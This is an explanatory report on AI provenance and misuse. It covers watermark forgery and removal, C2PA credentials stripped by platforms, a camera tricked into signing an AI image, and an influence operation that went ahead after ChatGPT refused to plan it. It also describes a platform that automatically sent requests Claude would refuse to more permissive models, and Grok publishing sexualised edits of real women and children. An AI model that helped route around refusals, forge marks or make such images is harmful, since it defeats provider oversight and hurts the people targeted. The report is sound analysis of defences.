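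Classifiers and watermark detectors are more useful together than either is alone. A classifier can pick out suspicious texts from any source, and the detectors can then check them for a specific company's watermark. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of human texts and the ten watermark detectors together wrongly flag 9.6%, about 0.1% would be wrongly flagged by both, provided their errors are independent. The watermark check can confirm only text with a mark that one of the detectors can read, so finding no watermark would not clear a student whose essay the classifier flagged.

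### Sharing keys without letting others forge the mark

The simplest common detector would hold every company's key, but anyone with a key can write marked text as well as detect it, because both tasks use the same scores. Someone with a leaked key could make a defamatory passage look like Claude's work, or a student's own essay look like ChatGPT's. The European Commission (2026) therefore counts the difficulty of forging a mark as part of a technique's reliability. It defines interoperability separately, as the feasibility of detection across providers and technologies.

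*DHMark* (2026) draws a similar distinction between public detection, which lets anyone look for a mark, and public verifiability, which also restricts who can create one. It proposes a public registry for checking marks that an authorised company has issued. Even then, a valid mark would not show that every word in a document came from that company's model.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), from Meta and the University of Maryland, propose watermarking text with two keys, publishing one and keeping the other secret. The software chooses one of the keys at random for each token, so each key governs about half of the text. The company publishes the public key in a detector that anyone can run or that other companies can build into their own tools.

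A forger with the public detector can raise the score under the published key but cannot see the score under the secret one, so the company can look for tampering by comparing the two. For each token, its software subtracts the secret-key score from the public-key score, then adds up the differences. In an untouched text, positive and negative differences are equally likely. The software randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and checks whether the real total is larger than almost all of the resulting totals. If it is, someone has probably forged the mark. An unusually low total suggests that someone tried to remove it.

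Milis and colleagues found that a public detector makes forgery easier, particularly if it reveals detailed scores instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their imbalance test caught most of the strongest forgeries. Public access helped much less with removing the mark, because ordinary rephrasing already removes it. This weakens the common argument that detectors should be kept secret to prevent removal, but not the argument about forgery. A forged text would look genuine to everyone who had only the public detector, and the person or company it was meant to discredit would have to ask the key's owner to run the imbalance test.

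Publishing half of the watermark also halves the signal the public can detect. In the worked example, marked text would average 0.55 under the published key. At 200 tokens, that is 1.4 standard errors above chance instead of 2.8. A public user would need 800 tokens to reach 2.8 again.

Another solution is for each company to keep its own key and check submitted text with its own detector. Nemecek and colleagues propose a common interface through which a user could submit a text once and receive a score, with stated error rates, from each company. This would work even though OpenAI's method differs from Google's, and it wouldn't give any company the means to forge a rival's watermark.

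To control false alarms, such a service would need the scores, so that it could apply one stricter threshold to all ten. If it received only yes-or-no answers, each with a 1% false alarm rate, it could not tell a borderline result from a clear one, and the combined false alarm rate would remain 9.6%. Milis and colleagues' results suggest that showing the scores to the public would help forgers, so the service could keep them private and return a single verdict.

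A shared service for checking watermarks would need rules on who may use it and what the companies may do with the texts. A journalist who used it to check a leaked document would be sending the document to every participating AI company, so the companies would have to agree not to keep it.

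## Content Credentials and the platforms that strip them

Content Credentials don't require companies to share secret keys, because anyone can check a signature with the signer's public key. One free program can therefore read the records of every company that follows the standard. But social media platforms usually discard these records.

### One image and its record

When someone makes a picture with ChatGPT, OpenAI's software writes a set of short statements, which C2PA calls assertions. One states that the file is new and includes a code for its source type, in this case the output of a trained model. Others give the tool, the time and the picture's hash. The software lists all the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim, and embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the file as a manifest.

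If the user then crops the picture in Photoshop, the image data changes and the old hash no longer matches. Photoshop adds a second manifest with a new hash and a record of the crop, and keeps the first as history. A checking program tests the hash in the latest manifest and can trace the picture back to ChatGPT through the earlier ones. An editing program that doesn't support the standard breaks this chain.

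The checking program also has to check whether the signer is trusted, since anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a false record. C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the owners of keys and issue certificates to approved products. The program traces the certificate in the file back to this list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a "valid" result from a "trusted" one. "Valid" means that the record and the content are intact, but the signer may be unknown, or even a forger with a homemade key. "Trusted" means that the signer's certificate also traces back to the list, which rules out homemade keys.

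The certificate belongs to the tool, not the person using it. A publisher that wants to vouch for a picture must add a second signed statement with its own certificate, according to the IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

### What conformance means

A product has to pass C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, to get a certificate that traces to the trust list. Applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents about the product, and answer questions from the programme's staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

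OpenAI has a conforming generator, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone has a conforming camera. C2PA has more than 400 members, most of which have no conforming product. Companies can write credentials without passing the conformance programme, but other companies' software may not recognise those credentials.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) disputes C2PA's description of conformance as independent evidence that a product implements the standard correctly. Its security analysis found that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines the product's source code or how it functions. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), the organisers started this way because auditing was complex and they wanted to launch quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that conforming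 checkers sometimes contradict one another about the same image. A functional test might have caught this.

### Where the record gets lost

When the user posts the ChatGPT picture on a social network, the platform's software typically shrinks it to several sizes, compresses each version and writes new files. The new files won't have a manifest unless the platform has programmed the software to keep it.

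A platform that resizes a picture has to verify the original manifest and then sign a new one for each version. If it just copied the old manifest, the hash would not match the resized picture's data, and a checker would report tampering. The IPTC similarly advises publishers to sign each size of an image separately on their own websites.

A platform may read a credential, show a label and pass the credential on, or it may do only some of these. LinkedIn reads credentials and marks the picture with a small "cr" pin that users can click for details. But it strips the metadata from the copy it displays, so anyone who saves that copy has no credential to check.

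A screenshot also loses the Content Credentials record, because the phone makes a new file from the pixels on the screen. OpenAI and Google therefore add a watermark as a backup.

### Tests with files of known origin

Journalists and researchers have tested the platforms by posting AI-made files to see what happened to them. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, which it did by putting "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see.

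A single clip can't show how often platforms label AI content. It is better evidence of whether they strip Content Credentials, because a platform's software presumably processes similar videos the same way.

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a much larger test that October. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of AI images. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

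In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The IPTC traced many of the remaining failures to differences in how companies write and read the metadata. OpenAI and Google put the source type in a signed C2PA manifest but used different versions of the standard. Meta put it in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata.

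LinkedIn read only C2PA manifests, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both C2PA manifests and ordinary metadata but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests. Both platforms therefore recognised the output of two of the three companies, which is consistent with their scores of 67%. Instagram apparently read only ordinary metadata. The owners of at least four of the five platforms belonged to C2PA, so even companies that had agreed on a standard could not reliably read one another's files.

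*Drowning in AI Slop* reports the most recent test, from 21 September 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 files with ten AI tools and posted them from empty accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
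| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different AI tools and the second was so small that one more label on YouTube would have raised its rate by more than 12 percentage points. Instagram's improvement is too large to dismiss for these reasons, although Instagram shows some labels only in the post's description.

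The September results also suggest that credentials help. Eleven of the 17 files had a Content Credential that the researchers could verify. Platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads of these files (74%), including all eleven on Instagram, but only 8 of the 21 uploads of the other files (38%). Some of this difference may come from other signals, since several of the files with credentials also had a watermark.

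TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files even though their credentials were valid. TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee two months earlier. C2PA (2026) said at the time that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using credentials, watermarks and creators' disclosures. Like Google's count of watermarked files, this total doesn't show what share of AI content TikTok catches.

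Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, including as a Content Credential. YouTube did so for some files. If a user moves a labelled video from Instagram to another platform, the second platform may have to identify it as AI-generated from scratch.

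### Posts by people who may not want a label

In all these tests, the uploaders left the marks in place. To study ordinary posts, the same researchers collected 10,722 from the four platforms and examined 500 by hand. Of those 500, 400 came from searches for terms linked to public risks, such as "war" and "explosion". Among these 400, the researchers found 43 deepfakes, meaning fabricated images or videos realistic enough to pass as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had an AI label on the platform.

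The lower rate is consistent with some creators using generators that leave no marks or removing the marks before posting. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes had a readable mark when they were uploaded that the platform ignored. They may also have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they could not identify as AI-made had a platform's AI label, so labels sometimes identify AI content that trained people miss.

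### Why platforms discard or ignore the record

Platforms were removing metadata long before Content Credentials existed. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) cites Twitter's compression software, which strips ordinary photo metadata, and Facebook's removal of metadata for privacy. Another reason is file size. A manifest can include a thumbnail and a growing history of edits, and a platform that kept it would send the extra data to every viewer.

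Privacy is a more serious reason to strip Content Credentials. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that writes Content Credentials. If she later sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, the file's metadata could reveal who she is. The standard lets users redact sensitive details, but the IPTC warns that many tools don't yet support this well. The IPTC also describes the metadata as "removable by design", partly to leave users in control.

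However, this argument justifies removing a name or a location, and the statement that an AI model made a picture contains neither. A platform could delete the original manifest and sign a new one containing only that statement. The IPTC recommends something similar to news publishers, who can strip all existing metadata before publication and add back only what they are willing to vouch for.

Cost is also a weak excuse for the largest companies. The IPTC expects most of the cost for newsrooms to come from building signing into existing systems. A platform would have to sign an enormous number of files, but TikTok already writes credentials into files it has labelled. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

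Platforms have little commercial reason to label AI-made posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI-made. A platform that labels thoroughly might therefore lose some activity to one that doesn't, while much of the benefit would go to the public and to other platforms. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who co-founded a deepfake detection company, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Laws in the EU and California may change these incentives.

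The companies have said little in their defence. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first results. They said, without agreeing to be quoted, that labelling would improve over time. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that Content Credentials are one part of its strategy and that adoption will take time. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

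One advantage for platforms of reading credentials over guessing from the pixels is that a signed credential can settle a dispute with a creator, which a classifier's score cannot do. YouTube lets creators remove labels applied by the internal detection system it introduced in May 2026, presumably because the system makes mistakes, but it doesn't let them remove labels based on more reliable signals.

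### Certifying real photographs at the camera

Labelling AI content depends on the people who make fakes leaving the marks in place. An alternative is to certify real photographs, since honest photographers have a reason to keep the record. *Dream machine* (2026) recounts that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that platforms should concentrate on "fingerprinting real media". *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026) describes a similar change of purpose among broadcasters, including Ukraine's public broadcaster, which faces AI-made wartime disinformation.

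A camera that supports Content Credentials writes and signs a manifest when it takes a picture, much as an image generator does when it makes one. The manifest records details of the camera and a hash of the photograph. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Canon and Sony have since added it to some professional models, and Google to its Pixel phones. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts.

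This works best when a file goes directly from a photographer to a news agency and then to a newspaper, all of which can preserve the record. On social media, a camera's credential disappears as easily as a generator's. Suppose one real photograph in ten comes from a camera that signs, and one credential in five survives sharing. Then only 2% of real photographs reach viewers with a credential. If half of all pictures are AI-made, a missing camera credential raises the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 50.5%.

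The IPTC, which supports Content Credentials, hopes that their absence will one day be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy. Until most cameras attach credentials and most platforms preserve them, treating missing credentials as a warning would mainly cast suspicion on genuine pictures, particularly those from people with older phones or good reasons to stay anonymous. The World Privacy Forum warns that a lack of C2PA metadata can already count against content. A witness can avoid part of this problem by giving a picture to a news organisation, which checks it and signs it under its own name, but the public then has to trust the organisation's judgement.

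A camera's signature also shows only that the camera recorded something. If someone photographs an AI-made picture on a good screen, the file may have a genuine camera credential. The photograph may also evade a watermark check, since the EBU found that Google's detector failed on a photo of a screen showing an AI image. A real photograph with a false caption would pass these checks too.

Cameras can fail too. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked such an image with two tools that conform to the standard, one reported the signature as valid and the other as invalid. Neither reported the revocation, which the standard does not require them to look up. The researchers also changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro without triggering a warning,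 because the phone had stored the location in a part of the file that the signature did not protect.

Dates are another problem. The IPTC says recent versions of the standard have fixed earlier weaknesses, for example by requiring secure timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 and found that an attacker could still replace the timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Requiring a timestamp does not prevent this. Signatures can also become impossible to verify when certificates expire, although the standard's designers intended signatures to last indefinitely. An unchanged image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later.

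Golaszewski and colleagues consider the standard promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Several of their proposed fixes, such as mandatory revocation checks and signatures that cover the whole file, would make camera credentials more reliable. These fixes don't require cooperation from social media platforms, but they wouldn't help viewers when a platform deletes the credentials.

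## An influence operation that went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it

Watermarks and credentials don't stop users from taking a refused request elsewhere, and providers rarely learn what those users do next. OpenAI found out in one case in late 2025, when ChatGPT refused to plan a covert campaign against a Japanese politician and the same user returned about two weeks later with a report on the campaign's progress.

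### The plan and the status report

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom it links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

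The user already had a six-part outline. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would pose as foreign residents and email Japanese politicians to complain about her stance on immigration. They would stir up discontent over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and use anger about US tariffs to distract from relations with China. They would also spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing to it for a while.

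At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the same topics except Inner Mongolia. According to the user, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts, starting in late October, on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. The posts included memes that accused Takaichi of far-right connections or complained about US tariffs. In November, accounts began posting the same memes under a hashtag with the same meaning in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel had used both hashtags for versions of the same video, which suggested that the same operators had corrected their wording.

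Hardly anyone saw the posts. By 28 November, no version of the YouTube video had more than four views. The tweets typically got no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The investigators probably missed some posts, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

### What OpenAI saw and what it inferred

OpenAI could directly observe only what the user typed and how ChatGPT answered. Its other conclusions rest on the user's claims and on public posts.

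| Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The user wanted to discredit Takaichi | The user's request to ChatGPT |
| The campaign went ahead | The user's status report, and public posts with the same themes and a rare hashtag |
| It went ahead without ChatGPT | The posts do not appear to come from OpenAI's models |
| Police teams were trying out AI models on their own machines | The user's claims |

The refusal did not stop the campaign, but there is no proof that another model did the planning that ChatGPT had refused to do. The user may have finished the plan with another chatbot, or colleagues may have finished it without AI, since the outline already contained most of the ideas. There is better evidence for the posts, where someone probably used another company's model to make some of the images. One Pixiv account listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI does not think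 its models made them. But the operators may have intended to use a different image generator all along.

OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back. If the user had edited the status report by hand, or if OpenAI had banned the account immediately, OpenAI's records would have ended with a refusal in mid-October, which would have looked like a success. According to CyberScoop, all the activity OpenAI described came from a single account.

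ChatGPT helped a harassment operation with its paperwork, and investigators discovered the operation's scale through that help. A stricter model would have helped the user less but also left OpenAI with less to investigate.

### Hundreds of staff and models on their own machines

The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. In one report, the user wrote that 300 people in one province worked on these operations, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user listed more than 100 tactics, such as filing false complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts suspended.

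The reports the user shared with ChatGPT also described AI systems for monitoring people, profiling them, translating text and creating content. The teams seemed to rely mainly on locally run open-weight models, most of them Chinese. One monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, but if it is true, no provider's safeguards covered that work.

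OpenAI found public traces of several other activities the user described. For instance, the user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had already linked a website with that name in its logo to a Chinese influence operation in 2024. The user also described a false rumour that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an invented obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported on such posts in 2023.

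These matches make the user's account of the harassment more credible, but they don't verify the claims about AI. Officials may exaggerate their results or their use of new technology when reporting to their superiors. The effects on the targets are also hard to check. The user claimed some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether, but three of the accounts the user named as targets were still active at the end of November.

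### Why people use several models

People often use several models because each is good at something different. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a Russian operation called Stop News, which had returned after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024. Its operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news-style videos, and to write prompts that they apparently gave to another company's video generator, which OpenAI could not identify. A separate group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and to research how DeepSeek could automate more of the work. OpenAI didn't know whether they went on to use DeepSeek this way.

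Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, told Axios that investigators therefore get "just a glimpse" of how such actors use any one model. Anthropic likewise says it loses sight of influence operations once they go live, and has to rely on public sources and other companies' data.

In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an operation it called A2Z, run by the actor both companies had flagged. The following year, it recognised the actor in Anthropic's published account of another influence operation. OpenAI's ban may have driven the actor to Anthropic, but OpenAI did not claim this, and the actor may have been using both services from the start.

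Some cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report also involve work divided among several models. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps look authentic, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures. The studio had reasons to use several models even if none ever refused a request.

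A biology case in the same report is much stronger evidence that refusals push users to other models. A developer ran a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of these scientists worked on making viruses more transmissible, research that can help develop vaccines but also weapons. The developer built software that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

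Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the developer regained access within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic knows this because the developer used Claude to write much of the code. Anthropic does not claim the scientists intended harm, but the change means it will probably see fewer of the requests that concern it most.

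Refusals also seem to have pushed some distillation (training one model on another's outputs) toward other models. Anthropic reports that staff at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

Research has also shown that combining several models can sometimes enable misuse that none of them would enable alone, even if every request looks harmless to the provider that receives it.

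A provider may also discover a project too late for a ban to stop it. A consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, which disrupted further design work. But the finished platform runs on local models, so the intelligence service can keep using it.

### Chinese operators who chose ChatGPT

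Some operators use ChatGPT even though they can download a Chinese model that no foreign company can switch off. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Their users connected through VPNs, which hide their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

One group apparently worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. It posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other group produced comments and cartoons that criticised US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found it ironic that both had used American AI to produce content about American AI, and said it could not determine why they had done so.

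ChatGPT may write better English or make better cartoons than the models the staff could run themselves, or they may simply have been used to it. They kept using it even though they had to hide their location, could lose their accounts, and had some requests refused, such as one for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying. This suggests that switching to a local model would have had some drawback, at least in quality or convenience.

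In a case four months later, the operators hardly seem to have needed AI for their content. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian campaign called Dark Clark, which ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

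*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. Content missing from one provider's logs may therefore have come from another model or from people working without AI.

### Why reports on banned users cannot measure displacement

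Threat reports are a poor basis for estimating how often refused users go elsewhere, because a provider studies only the people it has caught. Guru and colleagues, for example, analysed 832 of the Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity that year, choosing those they knew enough about to classify their techniques.

The study therefore includes only attackers who used Claude, got caught and left a detailed trail. Someone who switched to another model after one refusal would probably not have left enough detail to be included, and someone who had only used DeepSeek could not have been.

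This affects what the study's figures mean. The share of actors whom Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Only 54 of the 832 actors (6.5%) had used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI more for preparation than for the later stages of an attack. But the 6.5% figure would be just as low if many attackers prepared with Claude and then switched to another model once they were inside.

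Another bias affects cases like the Takaichi campaign. People who abandon a project after a refusal have no status report to edit, so the provider never learns that they gave up. Suppose ChatGPT refuses to plan campaigns for 100 groups. Sixty give up and 40 carry on by other means, and four of those 40 later ask ChatGPT to edit a status report. OpenAI then knows what happened to only four campaigns, all of which went ahead, even though the refusals stopped 60.

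Now suppose that only five groups give up and 95 carry on, and that four again come back. OpenAI would have the same evidence, even though the refusals had achieved almost nothing. The published cases therefore show that some campaigns survive a refusal, but not what share do.

Companies can learn a little more from each other. After OpenAI warned Anthropic about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's service, Anthropic found an operation mass-producing political tweets in Kenya. But a tip about one actor doesn't show how often users go ahead after a refusal. To estimate that, several companies would have to compare what happened after a large group of users were refused.

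### Whether refusals move misuse or make it harder

On a pessimistic reading, a refusal only moves misuse to a place where the provider can't see it. The Takaichi campaign fits this reading well. Its hashtag was online within about two weeks of the refusal, so any delay was short. An organisation with hundreds of staff and its own AI models could easily plan propaganda without a chatbot's advice. Bans can have equally limited effects. In 2025, OpenAI banned accounts used to write posts for a Chinese operation about the South China Sea, but part of the operation's network on X stayed active.

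Refusals may still make operations slower, worse or easier to expose. The Takaichi campaign's first hashtag was less natural Japanese than its replacement, and ChatGPT could probably have suggested the better wording from the start. This is weak evidence that the refusal lowered the campaign's quality, because nobody knows whether the user would have asked for help with the hashtag.

The campaign's tiny audience is weak evidence that the refusal worked. The two Chinese operations in the June 2026 report used ChatGPT to help with their posts, and OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of them too. Another case in the February report suggests that audience size depends more on the account than on the text. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over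 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57.

OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably made the difference. The Takaichi campaign relied largely on new accounts, so it would probably have failed even if ChatGPT had planned it. Platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in a few days, which may well have limited the campaign more than the refusal did.

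The argument about exposure is more convincing, because a provider can learn what a user is planning even from a request it refuses. In this case, investigators also found a hashtag to search for and a detailed account of a much larger operation in the user's later requests. OpenAI could then publish what it had learned so that platforms and other AI companies could look for the same tactics.

That benefit depends on operators continuing to enter details of their work into a foreign chatbot, and each published report gives them a reason to stop. The Russian operators behind Dark Clark still used ChatGPT to report on something they claimed to have done in May 2026, three months after OpenAI had described how a Chinese user's status reports had exposed an operation. But the next operator could edit its status reports with a model on a local computer, where no AI company would see them.

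Planning a hashtag campaign takes little skill, so the Chinese police unit lost little when ChatGPT refused. Users of the biology platform wanted expert help, and when Claude refused, they lost the difference in quality between Claude and the competitor's model that answered instead.

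## Grok in January 2026, when one provider's limits were looser

Editing a photograph with AI takes no expertise, so a user refused by one image generator can easily try another. Around New Year 2026, users of X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised pictures. Other large providers banned such edits, but their bans did not protect the people in the photographs.

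### How the pictures spread

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes the episode, largely from what the companies told investigators. From March 2025, X users could ask the @Grok account to generate images, and about a month later they could ask it to edit existing ones. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and the edited version would appear in the same public thread. A new model in July 2025 kept faces closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people.

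*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and 8 January, @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January, xAI limited @Grok's image tool to paying subscribers and introduced measures to stop the account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. It says it extended those measures to the Grok app and website on 14 January.

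On the public @Grok account, the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing fell from more than half in late December to close to 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics, a European non-profit. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the account still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that users could still generate sexual content privately in the app and on the website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found explicit content there in June.

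### What the samples can show

Three groups estimated how much of @Grok's output was sexualised. Each had AI models classify a large number of images.

| Study | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
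| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 20,000 at random, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children, including some in swimwear | 65%, or 3 million |

CCDH applied its percentages to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a random sample of 20,000, the 65% estimate would typically be off by less than one percentage point through chance. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scale up to more than 23,000. Allowing for chance, the range is about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age.

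The definitions affect these estimates more than the sampling does. The New York Times counted only women, which partly explains why its estimate was 1.8 million and CCDH's was 3 million. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. Its total could therefore include a picture that a man requested of himself in swimming trunks.

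Such cases were probably a small minority. Bouchaud (2026) also examined 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok for the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*. Nearly all were replies, and 97.5% of those were under somebody else's post. That figure covers every kind of request, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. Only 6% of the images Bouchaud examined showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

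### Similar rules, looser filters

xAI's written rules resembled its rivals'. Its acceptable use policy banned sexualising children and depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". OpenAI's usage policies banned non-consensual intimate content, and Google's policy banned non-consensual intimate imagery and material made for sexual gratification.

The larger difference was in the products. Musk had promoted Grok as a less restricted chatbot, and in August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, according to TechSpot. Bouchaud documented Grok carrying out plain requests to put teenage girls in bikinis. WIRED reported in December 2025 that users had also got Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to put clothed women in bikinis, though those chatbots, unlike Grok, did not publish the result under the woman's own post.

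A rival's filter could not protect a woman from appearing in Grok's output, because the person who wanted the picture could choose any service that would make it. That person needed only a photograph that she or someone else had put online, so she was exposed even if she never used Grok.

Banning the worst offenders would also have achieved little, because about 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, an average of fewer than three each. Before launch, xAI had assessed the risk of malicious use and relied partly on limiting requests from people who were not logged in. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI had not considered that many users might each make a few such images.

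### A generator and a platform with one owner

xAI and X have belonged to the same parent company since March 2025, and SpaceX took over that parent in February 2026. Normally, someone who makes a harmful picture has to get it past two companies, first the generator and then the platform. With @Grok, a single reply both made the picture and published it.

Common ownership should have made the abuse easier to stop. Between them, X and xAI had the request, the account that made it and the finished picture, so they did not need a watermark or a competitor's tip to detect it. The coverage gap left other providers unable to act, but xAI could still see everything on the public account.

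The owner also had less reason to act quickly. X's head of product announced on 6 January that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. A provider loses users when it refuses such requests, whereas most of the harm from allowing them can fall on the people in the pictures. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. No court has yet tested that allegation, and the later bans and lawsuits show that being permissive can hurt a provider too.

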